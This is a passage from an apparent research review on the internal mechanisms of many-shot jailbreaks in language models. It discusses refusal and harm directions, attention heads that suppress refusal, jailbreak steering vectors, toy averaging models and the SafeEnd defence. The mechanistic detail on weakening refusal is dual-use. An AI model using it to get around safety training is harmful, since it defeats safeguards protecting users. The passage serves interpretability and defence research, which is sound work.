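In the capitals example, the end tokens are "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris", and the average goes to the last arrow. In a chat prompt, the end tokens would probably be near the close of each harmful reply, and the average would go to the formatting tokens just before the new reply. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from those formatting tokens. The same vector would therefore carry both a compliance signal and a refusal signal into later layers, and the reply would depend on how the two combine.

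### Evidence for this route in harmless tasks

Experiments on simple tasks support the first two stages. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves between positions in Gemma 2, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter version. They cut the connection between two positions by replacing what the later position reads from the earlier one with activations from a prompt of random words. They began with essentially Anil and colleagues' circuit, keeping only the connections from each input to its own answer, from each answer to the last arrow, and from the new input to the last arrow.

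The stripped-down circuit kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. Those two tasks also needed connections between demonstrations, mostly from each one to the next. With these connections added, the circuits recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy on all five tasks when the prompt had ten demonstrations. So the toy model's assumption that each demonstration produces its summary independently is only partly right.

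Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the last arrow receives from the answers. Substituting information from other valid demonstrations of the same task did not hurt performance, while substituting information from mismatched pairs largely destroyed it. So the connection carries information about the task rather than the particular words. Most of the top function-vector heads for each task were part of the circuit, and they contributed mostly to this connection.

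*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division of labour in the older Gemma 1 2B. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. "Task-detection" features were active where a demonstration had just completed a task, and "task-execution" features were active just before an answer was due, with about 90% of their activation on the arrows. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features. If harmful demonstrations work the same way, interfering with the summaries at the ends of the demonstrations should remove the compliance signal at the end of the prompt.

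All these tasks have short answers, though, and the summary of a long harmful reply may be spread over many tokens.

Anil and colleagues' experiments with mismatched topics fit the idea that the model averages over the demonstrations. When the final request was for deceptive content, demonstrations from all the other categories worked about as well as demonstrations of deception, but demonstrations from the discrimination category alone did not work. An average over one category would keep its topic along with the compliance, whereas varied topics would mostly cancel out. Passive dilution alone would not predict this difference.

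### Three ways to overcome refusal

A compliance vector could defeat refusal in at least three ways.

In **outvoting**, the refusal signal stays as strong as it would be without the demonstrations, but the compliance vector makes a compliant opening more likely than a refusal. The two signals point in unrelated directions and compete only through their effects on the output.

The compliance vector points partly against the refusal direction, so adding it to the residual stream weakens the refusal signal that later layers receive.

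**Loss of the harm signal.** The demonstrations change how the model represents the request itself. The model no longer represents it as harmful, so nothing triggers a refusal.

The closest evidence for competition between heads comes from a different jailbreak, which exploits a model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified the heads that contributed most to it and switched each one off. They called a head a "safety head" if switching it off made harmful replies more common, and a "continuation head" if it made them less common. In Llama 2 7B, on the AdvBench set of harmful requests, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the rate of harmful replies from 16% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

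So different heads in the same model can push towards refusal and towards compliance at once. But the experiment doesn't show whether continuation heads raise compliance by supporting a compliant opening (outvoting) or by weakening the refusal signal (cancellation). Deng and colleagues also generated only 32 tokens per reply, so their results are about how replies begin.

Other jailbreaks do weaken the refusal signal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model several refusal directions. The trained model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.07–0.08 with five of these directions on ordinary harmful prompts, and at most 0.03 on harmless prompts. Prompt-based jailbreaks lowered the similarity on harmful prompts by 10–58%. A 58% reduction would bring it down to about the level for harmless prompts, but a 10% reduction would leave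 most of the signal intact, so the model's compliance would need another explanation.

The refusal signal could also weaken because the heads that write it become less active, without any opposing vector. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that attack templates suppress some safety-related heads while others continue to represent the request as harmful. Ablating only eight of the heads that attacks suppress raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama 3 from 0% to over 95%. Demonstrations could therefore prevent refusal by suppressing a few such heads, even if the model still represents the request as harmful.

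Chen and colleagues report results on many-shot prompts that look more like loss of the harm signal. They fitted two axes to the main differences between harmful and harmless prompts, then placed between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activation moved steadily from the harmful side to the harmless side as they added demonstrations. However, they measured the activation at the final token. If that token belongs to the formatting after the request, harmful and harmless prompts differ there largely in refusal. The movement could then reflect a falling refusal signal, with the harm signal at the end of the request unchanged.

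### How experiments could separate them

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* suggests measuring the harm signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the formatting. Because a token can only receive information from earlier positions, a vector that attention heads add at the end of the formatting can't change the harm signal at the end of the request. To change that signal, the demonstrations would have to affect the tokens of the request itself. The position where an ablation restores refusal therefore helps show whether the demonstrations act on the request's tokens or only later, at the formatting.

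The table gives each version's simplest prediction for a many-shot prompt that produces compliance. "Demonstration heads" are the heads that carry task information from the demonstrations to later positions.

| Measurement or intervention | Outvoting | Cancellation | Loss of the harm signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm signal at the end of the request | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Refusal signal before the reply | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
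| Ablate demonstration heads from the end of the formatting onwards | Refusal returns, with little change in its signal | Refusal and its signal return | Little change |
| Ablate demonstration heads on the request's tokens | Little change | Little change | Both signals and refusal return |
| Reset the refusal signal to its level without demonstrations | Little change | Refusal returns | Refusal may return, but the harm signal stays low |

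A vector could also do both, cancelling part of the refusal signal and outweighing the rest. Resetting the signal would then restore refusal only some of the time.

The choice of layer affects the first two rows. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in later layers, especially layers 20 to 28, so a researcher measuring around layer 12 could easily mistake a fall in one signal for a fall in the other.

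Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For the persona and rewording jailbreaks, the harm and refusal signals were both strong there, even though the rewording had suppressed the harm signal in the prompt. The refusal signal came too late to stop the reply. So even when the harm signal is strong during a harmful reply, it may have been suppressed when the model began answering.

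Separating cancellation from a drop in the refusal heads' own output requires a breakdown by head. The strength of the refusal signal is the sum of what each component contributes to it:

r̂ᵀx = r̂ᵀo₁ + r̂ᵀo₂ + … + r̂ᵀo_m + (the rest)

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, x is the residual stream before the reply, and o₁ to o_m are the outputs of the attention heads up to that layer. "The rest" comes from the MLPs and the token's initial vector. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses projections of this kind to rank heads by importance for safety. In a many-shot prompt, direct cancellation would appear as negative contributions from heads that attend to the demonstrations, and passive dilution as smaller positive contributions from heads that attend to the request.

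An indirect effect could make these patterns look alike. Heads in one layer can change what heads in later layers attend to, so the demonstrations might weaken refusal without any head writing a vector against it. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to defeat safety training, work in a similar way. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues found these suffixes suppress the refusal direction and redirect the attention of heads that contribute to it. A researcher could test for this effect in a many-shot prompt by ablating the demonstration heads and checking whether the refusal heads' attention returns to the request.

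The strength of the intervention also affects the result. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tried to reduce compliance with jailbreaks by scaling the outputs of selected heads to between half and double their usual size, or by adjusting their attention. The effects were weak and inconsistent, even for heads that mattered when removed completely. Fully ablating the top-ranked heads reduced harmful compliance much more and left harmless behaviour mostly unchanged. The absence of a change after halving a head's output is therefore weak evidence about whether that head contributes to the jailbreak.

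### The average in the toy model

Anil and colleagues' toy model also makes a prediction about the number of demonstrations. Let vᵢ be the vector that the averaging head would write if it attended only to demonstration i. With n demonstrations it writes

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n

The probability that the jailbreak succeeds is f(x + hₙ), where x stands for the final question and f for everything the later layers do.

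The demonstrations are random draws from a large collection. Let v be the mean of the vectors over the whole collection, and let K be their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The average hₙ over the n demonstrations in a particular prompt differs from v by an error dₙ = hₙ − v. By the central limit theorem, this error is approximately normal for large n, with mean zero and covariance K/n.

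When the error is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the success probability by its value at v plus corrections for slope and curvature:

f(x + hₙ) ≈ f(x + v) + ∇f · dₙ + ½ dₙᵀH dₙ

The gradient ∇f gives the slope of f in every direction, and the matrix H gives its curvature. Averaged over many random prompts, the slope term disappears, because the errors in opposite directions balance out. The curvature term remains, because it depends on squared errors, and these have an average size proportional to 1/n. The expected success rate is therefore

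E[f(x + hₙ)] ≈ f(x + v) + Tr(HK)/(2n)

where Tr(HK) is the sum of the diagonal entries of HK. (Anil and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the rate.) Each doubling of n halves the remaining distance to the limit f(x + v). This is a power law with an exponent of one, whereas the exponents they fitted to real models vary with model size.

The limit doesn't depend on n, the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations remove noise, but the average of 200 identical vectors has the same length as the average of two.

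Removing noise can even lower the success rate. Suppose that f is an S-shaped logistic curve, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and that the vectors vary along a single dimension with a variance of 4. If the limit is at z = 2, where success is 88.1% likely, the formula gives an average success rate of 86.5% for 10 demonstrations and 87.9% for 100. If the limit is at z = −2, where success is 11.9% likely, the same increase in demonstrations lowers the average from 13.5% to 12.1%. Noise occasionally makes a model that usually refuses comply, and this happens less often with a longer prompt. In this example, averaging out noise moves the model towards a fixed limit, so it can't explain a change from almost always refusing to usually complying.

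### Attention to the start of the prompt

The appendix mentions another source of a 1/n curve, which can produce such a change. Attention heads also attend to tokens other than the ends of the demonstrations, including the special token that marks the start of the prompt. There is only one start token however long the prompt is, so its share of attention falls as demonstrations are added. If it gets w times as much weight as one demonstration, the head writes

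hₙ = [n/(n + w)] v + [w/(n + w)] v_start

where v_start is the vector that the head reads from the start token, and the noise is left out for simplicity. In Anil and colleagues' notation, w = e^(−δ), where δ is how far the start token's attention score is below that of a demonstration. For large n, the start token's share is close to w/n, so this effect also shrinks as 1/n. But it changes the average vector itself, and if v_start has little to do with the task, the part that encodes compliance gets stronger as n grows.

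Suppose, for illustration, that the start token receives as much attention as 20 demonstrations and contributes nothing to compliance. Then n demonstrations together receive n/(n + 20) of the attention. Suppose also that the refusal signal has a constant strength of 1, and that the model complies when the compliance signal is stronger. The table shows two cases. If the head attended only to the demonstrations, the compliance signal would reach a strength of 1.5 in one case and 0.9 in the other.

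| Demonstrations | Share of attention | Compliance signal, maximum 1.5 | Compliance signal, maximum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 95% | 1.43 | 0.86 |

With a maximum of 1.5, the signals are equal at 40 demonstrations and compliance wins beyond that. With a maximum of 0.9, refusal wins at any length. In general, for a maximum strength of c times the refusal signal, the crossing comes at

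n = w/(c − 1)

and there is no crossing if c is 1 or less. The crossing point is very sensitive when c is close to 1. Lowering c from 1.5 to 1.1 moves it from 40 demonstrations to 200, and lowering it a little further removes it altogether. Safety training that strengthened refusal enough would therefore stop the jailbreak at every length, if real models worked like this.

The start-token effect is a form of dilution. A longer prompt takes attention away from the start token, just as passive dilution takes attention away from the harmful request, and both changes follow the same kind of formula. A success curve that approaches its limit as 1/n therefore can't distinguish the two hypotheses. They differ in where the lost attention goes. In the toy model, compliance increases only because the attention goes to demonstrations of compliance. Neutral text of the same length would also reduce the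 start token's share, but the head would have no compliance vector to pass on.

Both kinds of dilution could also happen together. The calculation above holds the refusal signal constant, but if that signal also weakened as the prompt grew, the compliance signal could exceed it even with a maximum compliance strength of 0.9.

### Can the signal keep growing?

An average depends on the mix of examples in the prompt. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to retrieve particular characters from a string, with only one task in each training prompt. When half the examples in a test prompt showed one retrieval task and half another, the model gave each task's answer a probability of roughly 50%. Large pretrained models followed the proportions less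 closely. GPT-3.5, for instance, gave a much higher probability to naming a country's capital than to two other tasks with equally many examples. The paper also proves that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks at once by averaging markers of the tasks it has identified.

In a standard many-shot jailbreak, all the demonstrations are harmful, whether there are five or 256. The proportion of harmful demonstrations therefore can't explain why the longer prompt works when the shorter one fails. Something must grow with the number of demonstrations, such as their share of a head's attention or the strength of the compliance signal.

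Chen and colleagues propose that the signal accumulates. They treat the demonstrations as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each harmful example shifts the model's internal state a little further, as a training step would. They describe the movement they observed as "accumulative vector addition". Yet their equation for the shift in activations divides the sum of the examples' effects by N, the number of examples. If each example has the same effect g, the total is

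(η/N) × N × g = ηg

where η is the step size. This doesn't grow with N unless η does. Another of their equations, for changes in the effective MLP weights, does add one update after another, so their theory doesn't settle whether the signal accumulates or averages. Nor do their measurements, which stop at 16 demonstrations. In the illustration above, the demonstrations' share of attention rises from 5% with one demonstration to 44% with 16, which would also move the activation steadily in one direction.

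Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed a more explicit account of accumulation. They treat each demonstration as evidence for one of two ways of answering, such as expressing a psychopathic persona or a neutral one. The log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

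The constant b represents the model's initial preference, which is negative if it disfavours the persona, and N is the number of demonstrations. The exponent α makes later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. The term am is the effect of activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector for the persona to the residual stream with strength m. The two answers are equally likely at

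N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

As long as γ is positive and α is below 1, the evidence grows without limit, so a stronger initial preference against the persona only delays the crossing. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and no steering, the crossing occurs at 16 demonstrations for a starting value of b = −4 and at 64 for b = −8. In the averaging model, by contrast, a strong enough refusal signal prevents the crossing.

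Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas and up to 128 demonstrations. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities in held-out data, and its predicted crossing points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. The model needed fewer demonstrations when steered towards the persona and more when steered away from it. This supports the idea that demonstrations and an added vector can act on the same quantity, as a task representation would. But the tests used one-word answers about personality, not harmful requests. A good fit to the output probabilities also doesn't show which heads produce them, and a compliance signal that levelled off only after several hundred demonstrations might fit the same data well.

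An averaging head could also be part of a system that accumulates evidence. Its output contains information about the number of demonstrations, because their share of attention rises with n. In the illustration, the ratio of the demonstrations' share to the start token's is n/20, which has no upper limit, and later layers could in principle calculate it. The signal could also grow through the connections that Bakalova and colleagues found between demonstrations. If each harmful exchange makes the model represent the next one more clearly as compliance, later summaries will be stronger than earlier ones, and their average will rise as demonstrations are added.

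Neither account easily explains one of Bigelow and colleagues' results. They calculated steering vectors from prompts with several demonstrations and from single questions, and scaled them all to the same length. The vectors from the longer prompts had a weaker effect than those from single questions, and Bigelow and colleagues could not explain why. Averaging should give the vectors from longer prompts a cleaner direction, and accumulated evidence might be expected to do the same.

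## What has been measured inside models given false or harmful examples?

Most experiments on task representations used correct, harmless demonstrations. The earliest causal evidence about bad ones comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models examples with wrong labels and looked for the attention heads responsible for copying the mistakes.

### Wrong labels and the heads that copy them

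The team used 14 text-classification datasets, covering subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. In the misleading prompts, they changed the labels consistently, so that every positive film review, for instance, was marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct labels. Random labels lowered it by only 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the label given by the false rule, so it was following the rule and not just making random errors.

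Halawi and colleagues looked for where in the network this happened by converting the residual stream after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Correct and incorrect demonstrations gave similar accuracy in the early layers. From a "critical layer" onward, accuracy kept improving with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. On all but one dataset, stopping at layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. All 11 models in the study, including three trained to follow instructions, did better on average when stopped early.

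The next experiment switched off either the attention heads or the MLPs in the late layers. The table gives average accuracy with wrong labels, and the standard error is about 1.5 points.

| Model | Intact | Late attention heads off | Late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for nearly all of the damage that the late layers do, but removing the late heads in GPT-NeoX made no clear difference.

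Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy false labels, which they called false induction heads. Suppose a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the new input is "beet". A false induction head attends to the labels that followed the other vegetables and makes "sport" more likely. To find such heads, the team scored each one on a toy task of this kind:

score = (attention to labels of same-category examples) − (attention to all other labels)/(number of labels − 1)

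Setting the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets, and hardly changed accuracy with correct labels. Removing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, each of the highest-scoring heads raised the wrong label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with about zero for random heads.

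More than half of the gap remained, so other components must contribute, or zeroing the heads itself did some damage. The work came out a few months before Todd and colleagues described function vectors, and it doesn't test whether any of the five heads carry one. Yin and Steinhardt later found that overlap between induction heads and heads that carry function vectors can make induction heads look more important than they are.

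Complying with a new harmful request differs from copying a wrong label because the answer isn't already in the prompt. False induction heads also attend to earlier examples in the same category as the new input. Many-shot jailbreaks work about as well with varied demonstrations on other subjects, so the relevant heads would have to respond to something more general. The experiments also didn't measure how examples overcome refusal, since most of the models had no safety training and Halawi and colleagues didn't test refusal in the three that followed instructions.

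The models often represented the right answer in their middle layers, then lost it when attention heads in later layers attended to the false examples. The same sequence may occur with harmful examples, in which case a safety-trained model might represent a request as harmful in its middle layers and still comply.

### The drift towards harmless prompts

Chen and colleagues measured activations in many-shot jailbreaks and found the steady drift from the harmful to the harmless side described above. With one demonstration, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were among those of ordinary harmful prompts. With 16, they formed a separate cluster entirely on the harmless side.

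Chen and colleagues didn't test harmless demonstrations, refusals or unrelated text of the same length, any of which might also move the activation. They fitted their two axes to single prompts, but a prompt with 16 exchanges differs from those in length and format as well as in what it demonstrates. A two-dimensional projection also leaves out movement in other directions and can't identify which heads caused the drift.

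The drift doesn't match the models' behaviour very closely either. Qwen's activation had reached the harmless side by 16 demonstrations. Yet with 32, Qwen gave harmful answers to only 39.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in the paper's main results, and to only 22% in a separate test of longer prompts. If the position on these axes decided whether the model complied, we would expect a much higher rate. The comparison is rough, because the plot follows one request and the success rates cover many.

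Llama's success rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, and adding more, up to 256, did not raise it. An averaged signal would level off like this by itself, but an accumulating signal would level off only if something else limited it.

### Is a many-shot prompt a form of fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning on N harmful examples changes the weights θ₀ to

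θ_harm = θ₀ − α(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where α is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. Subtracting the gradient makes the harmful reply in that example more probable. A prompt leaves the weights alone, but Chen and colleagues argue that it has an equivalent effect on the activations.

The first part of their argument concerns the MLPs. Let a be the vector that attention passes to an MLP with weight matrix W, and let d be the change in that vector when the prompt contains one more token. Define new weights

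W′ = W + (Wd)aᵀ/(aᵀa)

Multiplying W′ by the old input a gives Wa + Wd, which equals W(a + d), the old weights applied to the new input. So the effect of each token on the MLP's input can be rewritten as a small change to the MLP's weights. This is true of any text, including a cake recipe, and the algebra doesn't show whether the W′ produced by harmful examples resembles the result of training on them.

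The second part is supposed to establish the resemblance. Chen and colleagues write the activation Z for the request x, after the model has read the demonstrations, as

Z*(x) = Z(x; θ − (η/N)(g₁ + … + g_N))

They then use a Taylor expansion to show that, if reading the demonstrations is equivalent to a step of gradient descent, the activation moves in the direction given by the gradients. The equation already assumes this equivalence, so the expansion can't confirm it.

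The activation formula also averages the gradients, whereas the fine-tuning formula sums them, so the two agree only if η = αN. The implicit step for 256 demonstrations would then have to be 256 times as large as for one. But the expansion drops all terms of order η² and higher, which is justified only when η is small. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the long prompts that the theory is meant to explain. Chen and colleagues describe their theory as an approximation that omits details of the architecture and of how particular models were aligned.

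A direct test of whether prompts work like fine-tuning would be to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and compare it with the original model given the same demonstrations in a prompt. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, but work on emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, suggests a way to compare the effects on attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Restoring the original contributions of five selected heads in each version reduced its misbehaviour more than restoring random heads did. If prompts work like fine-tuning, harmful demonstrations in a prompt should change what the same heads do.

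Misbehaviour can also spread from examples in a prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in the context made some models misbehave more broadly when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, rather than as evidence to consult. This framing should make little difference if each example works like a fine-tuning step whatever its role in the prompt. The fine-tuning theory could still explain the result if framing changes how much attention each example gets, and thus the size of its step, but the result fits more naturally with the idea that the model infers what it is supposed to do.

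### The one-refusal defence

Chen and colleagues derived a defence from the fine-tuning theory. If harmful examples push the activation one way, an example of a refusal should push it back. Their method, SafeEnd, adds a fixed exchange, made up of a harmful question and a short refusal, to the end of every prompt, after the user's request. The table gives the rate at which an automatic classifier judged answers to many-shot prompts harmful on HarmBench and on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

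| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The defence still worked with as many as 256 harmful demonstrations, keeping Llama's rate at or below about 4%. It did little harm to ordinary use. With the defence, Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, compared with 9.0% without it. Its average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6.

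One refusal can undo the effect of hundreds of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models especially sensitive to refusals, so that one refusal produces a much larger implicit gradient than one harmful example, but they didn't measure either gradient.

The refusal's position made a large difference. On HarmBench, Llama gave harmful answers 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. This is hard to explain with the activation formula, which adds up the gradients regardless of their order. The formula for the MLP weights could more easily account for an effect of order, because it processes tokens one at a time. A simpler explanation is that recent examples influence models more. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* reports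 a strong recency bias when harmful and harmless demonstrations appear in different orders.

Chen and colleagues' account of how the defence works also has a problem. They write the activation at the request as the sum of a harmful shift and a safe one. But the refusal comes after the request, and a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. The refusal therefore can't change activations on the request's own tokens, only those at later positions, such as where the reply begins. Chen and colleagues tested the defence by looking at the replies and didn't report whether the activations moved back.

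SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two other jailbreaks to 0% in all four models. Those jailbreaks escalate over a conversation and don't rely on a long list of demonstrations, so the defence may work by triggering refusal regardless of what had weakened it. That would make SafeEnd useful in practice, but its success would be weak evidence for any particular theory of many-shot jailbreaks.

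### What happens in other jailbreaks

Head-level studies of jailbroken models give some idea of which version of the task hypothesis is realistic (outvoting, cancellation or loss of the harm signal). The most relevant is *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, because its jailbreaks include many-shot prompts. It examines Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and keeps only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken. Of about 10,000 attempts, 378 met this condition for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The main results pool all the types of jailbreak, so they don't show whether many-shot prompts follow the general pattern.

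The study measures how much each head contributes to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction. Successful jailbreaks reduced the contribution of 21 heads in Llama 3 and 20 in Llama 2, mostly in the first four layers. They increased the contribution of 17 other heads in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, mostly in the middle layers. The effect described above, of disabling heads in the first group, was specific to those heads. Intervening on all of them made Llama 3 answer 99.5% of plain harmful requests and Llama 2 answer 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for random heads.

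The heads' activity can also be split by the tokens they attended to. In the heads that the jailbreaks suppressed, the text added by the jailbreak contributed about −1.5, in units of the standard deviation for harmless prompts. If the added text lowered the signal only by drawing attention away from the request, its own contribution would be around zero. The negative contribution means that the content of the added text works against refusal. However, the request's own tokens contributed close to zero in both groups of heads, and loss of attention could be part of the reason.

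Some of the refusal signal survived successful jailbreaks. In the middle layers, the heads' average activation along the refusal direction was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 72% in Llama 3. These averages ignore the sign, so they count heads that push against refusal as well as heads that support it, and the surviving signal may be weaker than they suggest. But a detector that read only the models' internal activations recognised harmful prompts well, so the models had information about harm that didn't always lead them to refuse. Across ten test sets, the detector scored 0.888 out of 1 with Llama 3, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals.

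This looks like partial cancellation of the refusal signal, or suppression of the heads that write it, where something else outweighs the signal that remains. Deng and colleagues found more direct signs of competition between heads in their continuation jailbreak. In Llama 2 7B, the most influential heads were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* covers only layers 0 to 14 of the same model, so the two studies describe different parts of the network and could both be right. Deng and colleagues also found that safety heads behave differently in Llama and Qwen, so it is risky to generalise from one model family.

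Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more support for loss of the harm signal. They compared 26 types of jailbreak in seven chat models. For each type that worked, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a request's activation with the jailbreak and without it. The vectors for different types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four models they studied most closely. In three of those models, the vectors pointed away from a harmfulness direction.

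Subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak usually stopped the others from working. In Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, only 2.3% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked on average, compared with 66% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the vectors before subtracting them, 48% still worked. In another model, MPT 7B, removing that component made almost no difference. They conclude that suppressing harmfulness is the main mechanism that jailbreaks share in most of the models, but not the only one.

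Their harmfulness direction may partly be a refusal direction. They measured it at the end of the instruction, close to where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, and validated it by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions. Averaging over all the instruction's tokens instead gave similar but mostly weaker results. A reduction along this direction could therefore be a loss of the harm signal, cancellation, or both.

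Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately in three jailbreaks, and the results differed. The persona jailbreak fits cancellation or suppression of the refusal heads, and disguising the request as code fits loss of the harm signal. Rewording the request doesn't fit any of the three versions on its own. The model no longer represented the request as harmful, but the refusal signal stayed high and the model still complied, so something must have outweighed that signal.

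Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, this moved the persona and rewording jailbreaks into the region of ordinary harmful prompts and cut the average jailbreak success rate by a factor of 4.67. This suggests that the gap between the two signals affects whether jailbreaks work, but the training also included examples of refusals, which would have helped on their own.

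Results on other jailbreaks therefore don't show which version applies to many-shot prompts. Ball and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaks among the types that may work through quite different processes.

### Has anyone found a compliance function vector?

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study that extracts a function vector from harmful demonstrations in a safety-trained model, or that ablates function-vector heads while such demonstrations are in the prompt. Such a study may still exist, because the searches were not exhaustive and didn't cover blogs or forums, where interpretability researchers also publish. Until one is found, the compliance task representation remains a hypothesis, supported by results on harmless tasks and on other jailbreaks.

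Ball and colleagues ran the closest thing to a transfer experiment, reported in an earlier version of their work, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024). They added each jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests. One of the jailbreaks includes a few examples of harmful requests and replies. With the vector from that jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers 44% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 19% with a random vector. So a vector taken from a prompt with harmful examples can make a model comply without the examples in the prompt, as the task hypothesis predicts.

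But it may not be a compliance task vector. That jailbreak also contains instructions about the task and the format of the reply, and the vector reflects those too. Vectors from jailbreaks with no examples, including strings of meaningless characters, worked about as well or better in most cases. These vectors may share only a direction away from refusal. They also came from the whole residual stream, so they don't show whether function-vector heads wrote the relevant part. Ball and colleagues chose the four models because they were easy to jailbreak.

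The 2024 version also includes a small test of a "helpfulness" direction in Vicuna 13B. The idea, which is close to outvoting, was that a jailbreak might strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful until it exceeds the effect of recognising harm. Helpfulness and harmfulness were inversely related, but Ball and colleagues couldn't draw firm conclusions about how jailbreaks change the balance between them.

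The missing experiment looks feasible. Llama 3.1 8B has public weights, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it gave harmful answers to more than 60% of HarmBench requests with at most 64 demonstrations, so there would be plenty of successes and failures to compare. Researchers could use Todd and colleagues' method to find the attention heads that restore compliance when the demonstrated replies don't match the requests or are refusals. The heads might differ between these two cases, because mismatched replies disrupt the general task of answering questions, while refusals change only whether the assistant complies.

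Any such experiment would have to separate compliance from style. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, every demonstrated reply in one test began with the same fixed string. Some models copied the string without complying, and others complied without copying it. A model that refuses in the demonstrated format has learned that format from the examples but not the willingness to answer, so a vector from its activations could transfer the format without affecting refusal.

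## Why does harmful compliance rise along a regular curve as examples are added?

Much of the evidence about many-shot jailbreaks comes from the models' outputs, because there is no compliance vector to measure directly. Anil and colleagues tracked how the probability of particular harmful replies changed as they added demonstrations. This method can detect changes that don't show up in success rates, because a harmful reply can become a hundred times more probable while the model still refuses almost every time.

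They used negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable replies. Averaged over many harmful questions, it followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations) = C n^(−α) + K

- **n** is the number of demonstrations.
- **C** sets the starting level. With one demonstration, the average is C + K. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and C determines the line's height, or intercept.
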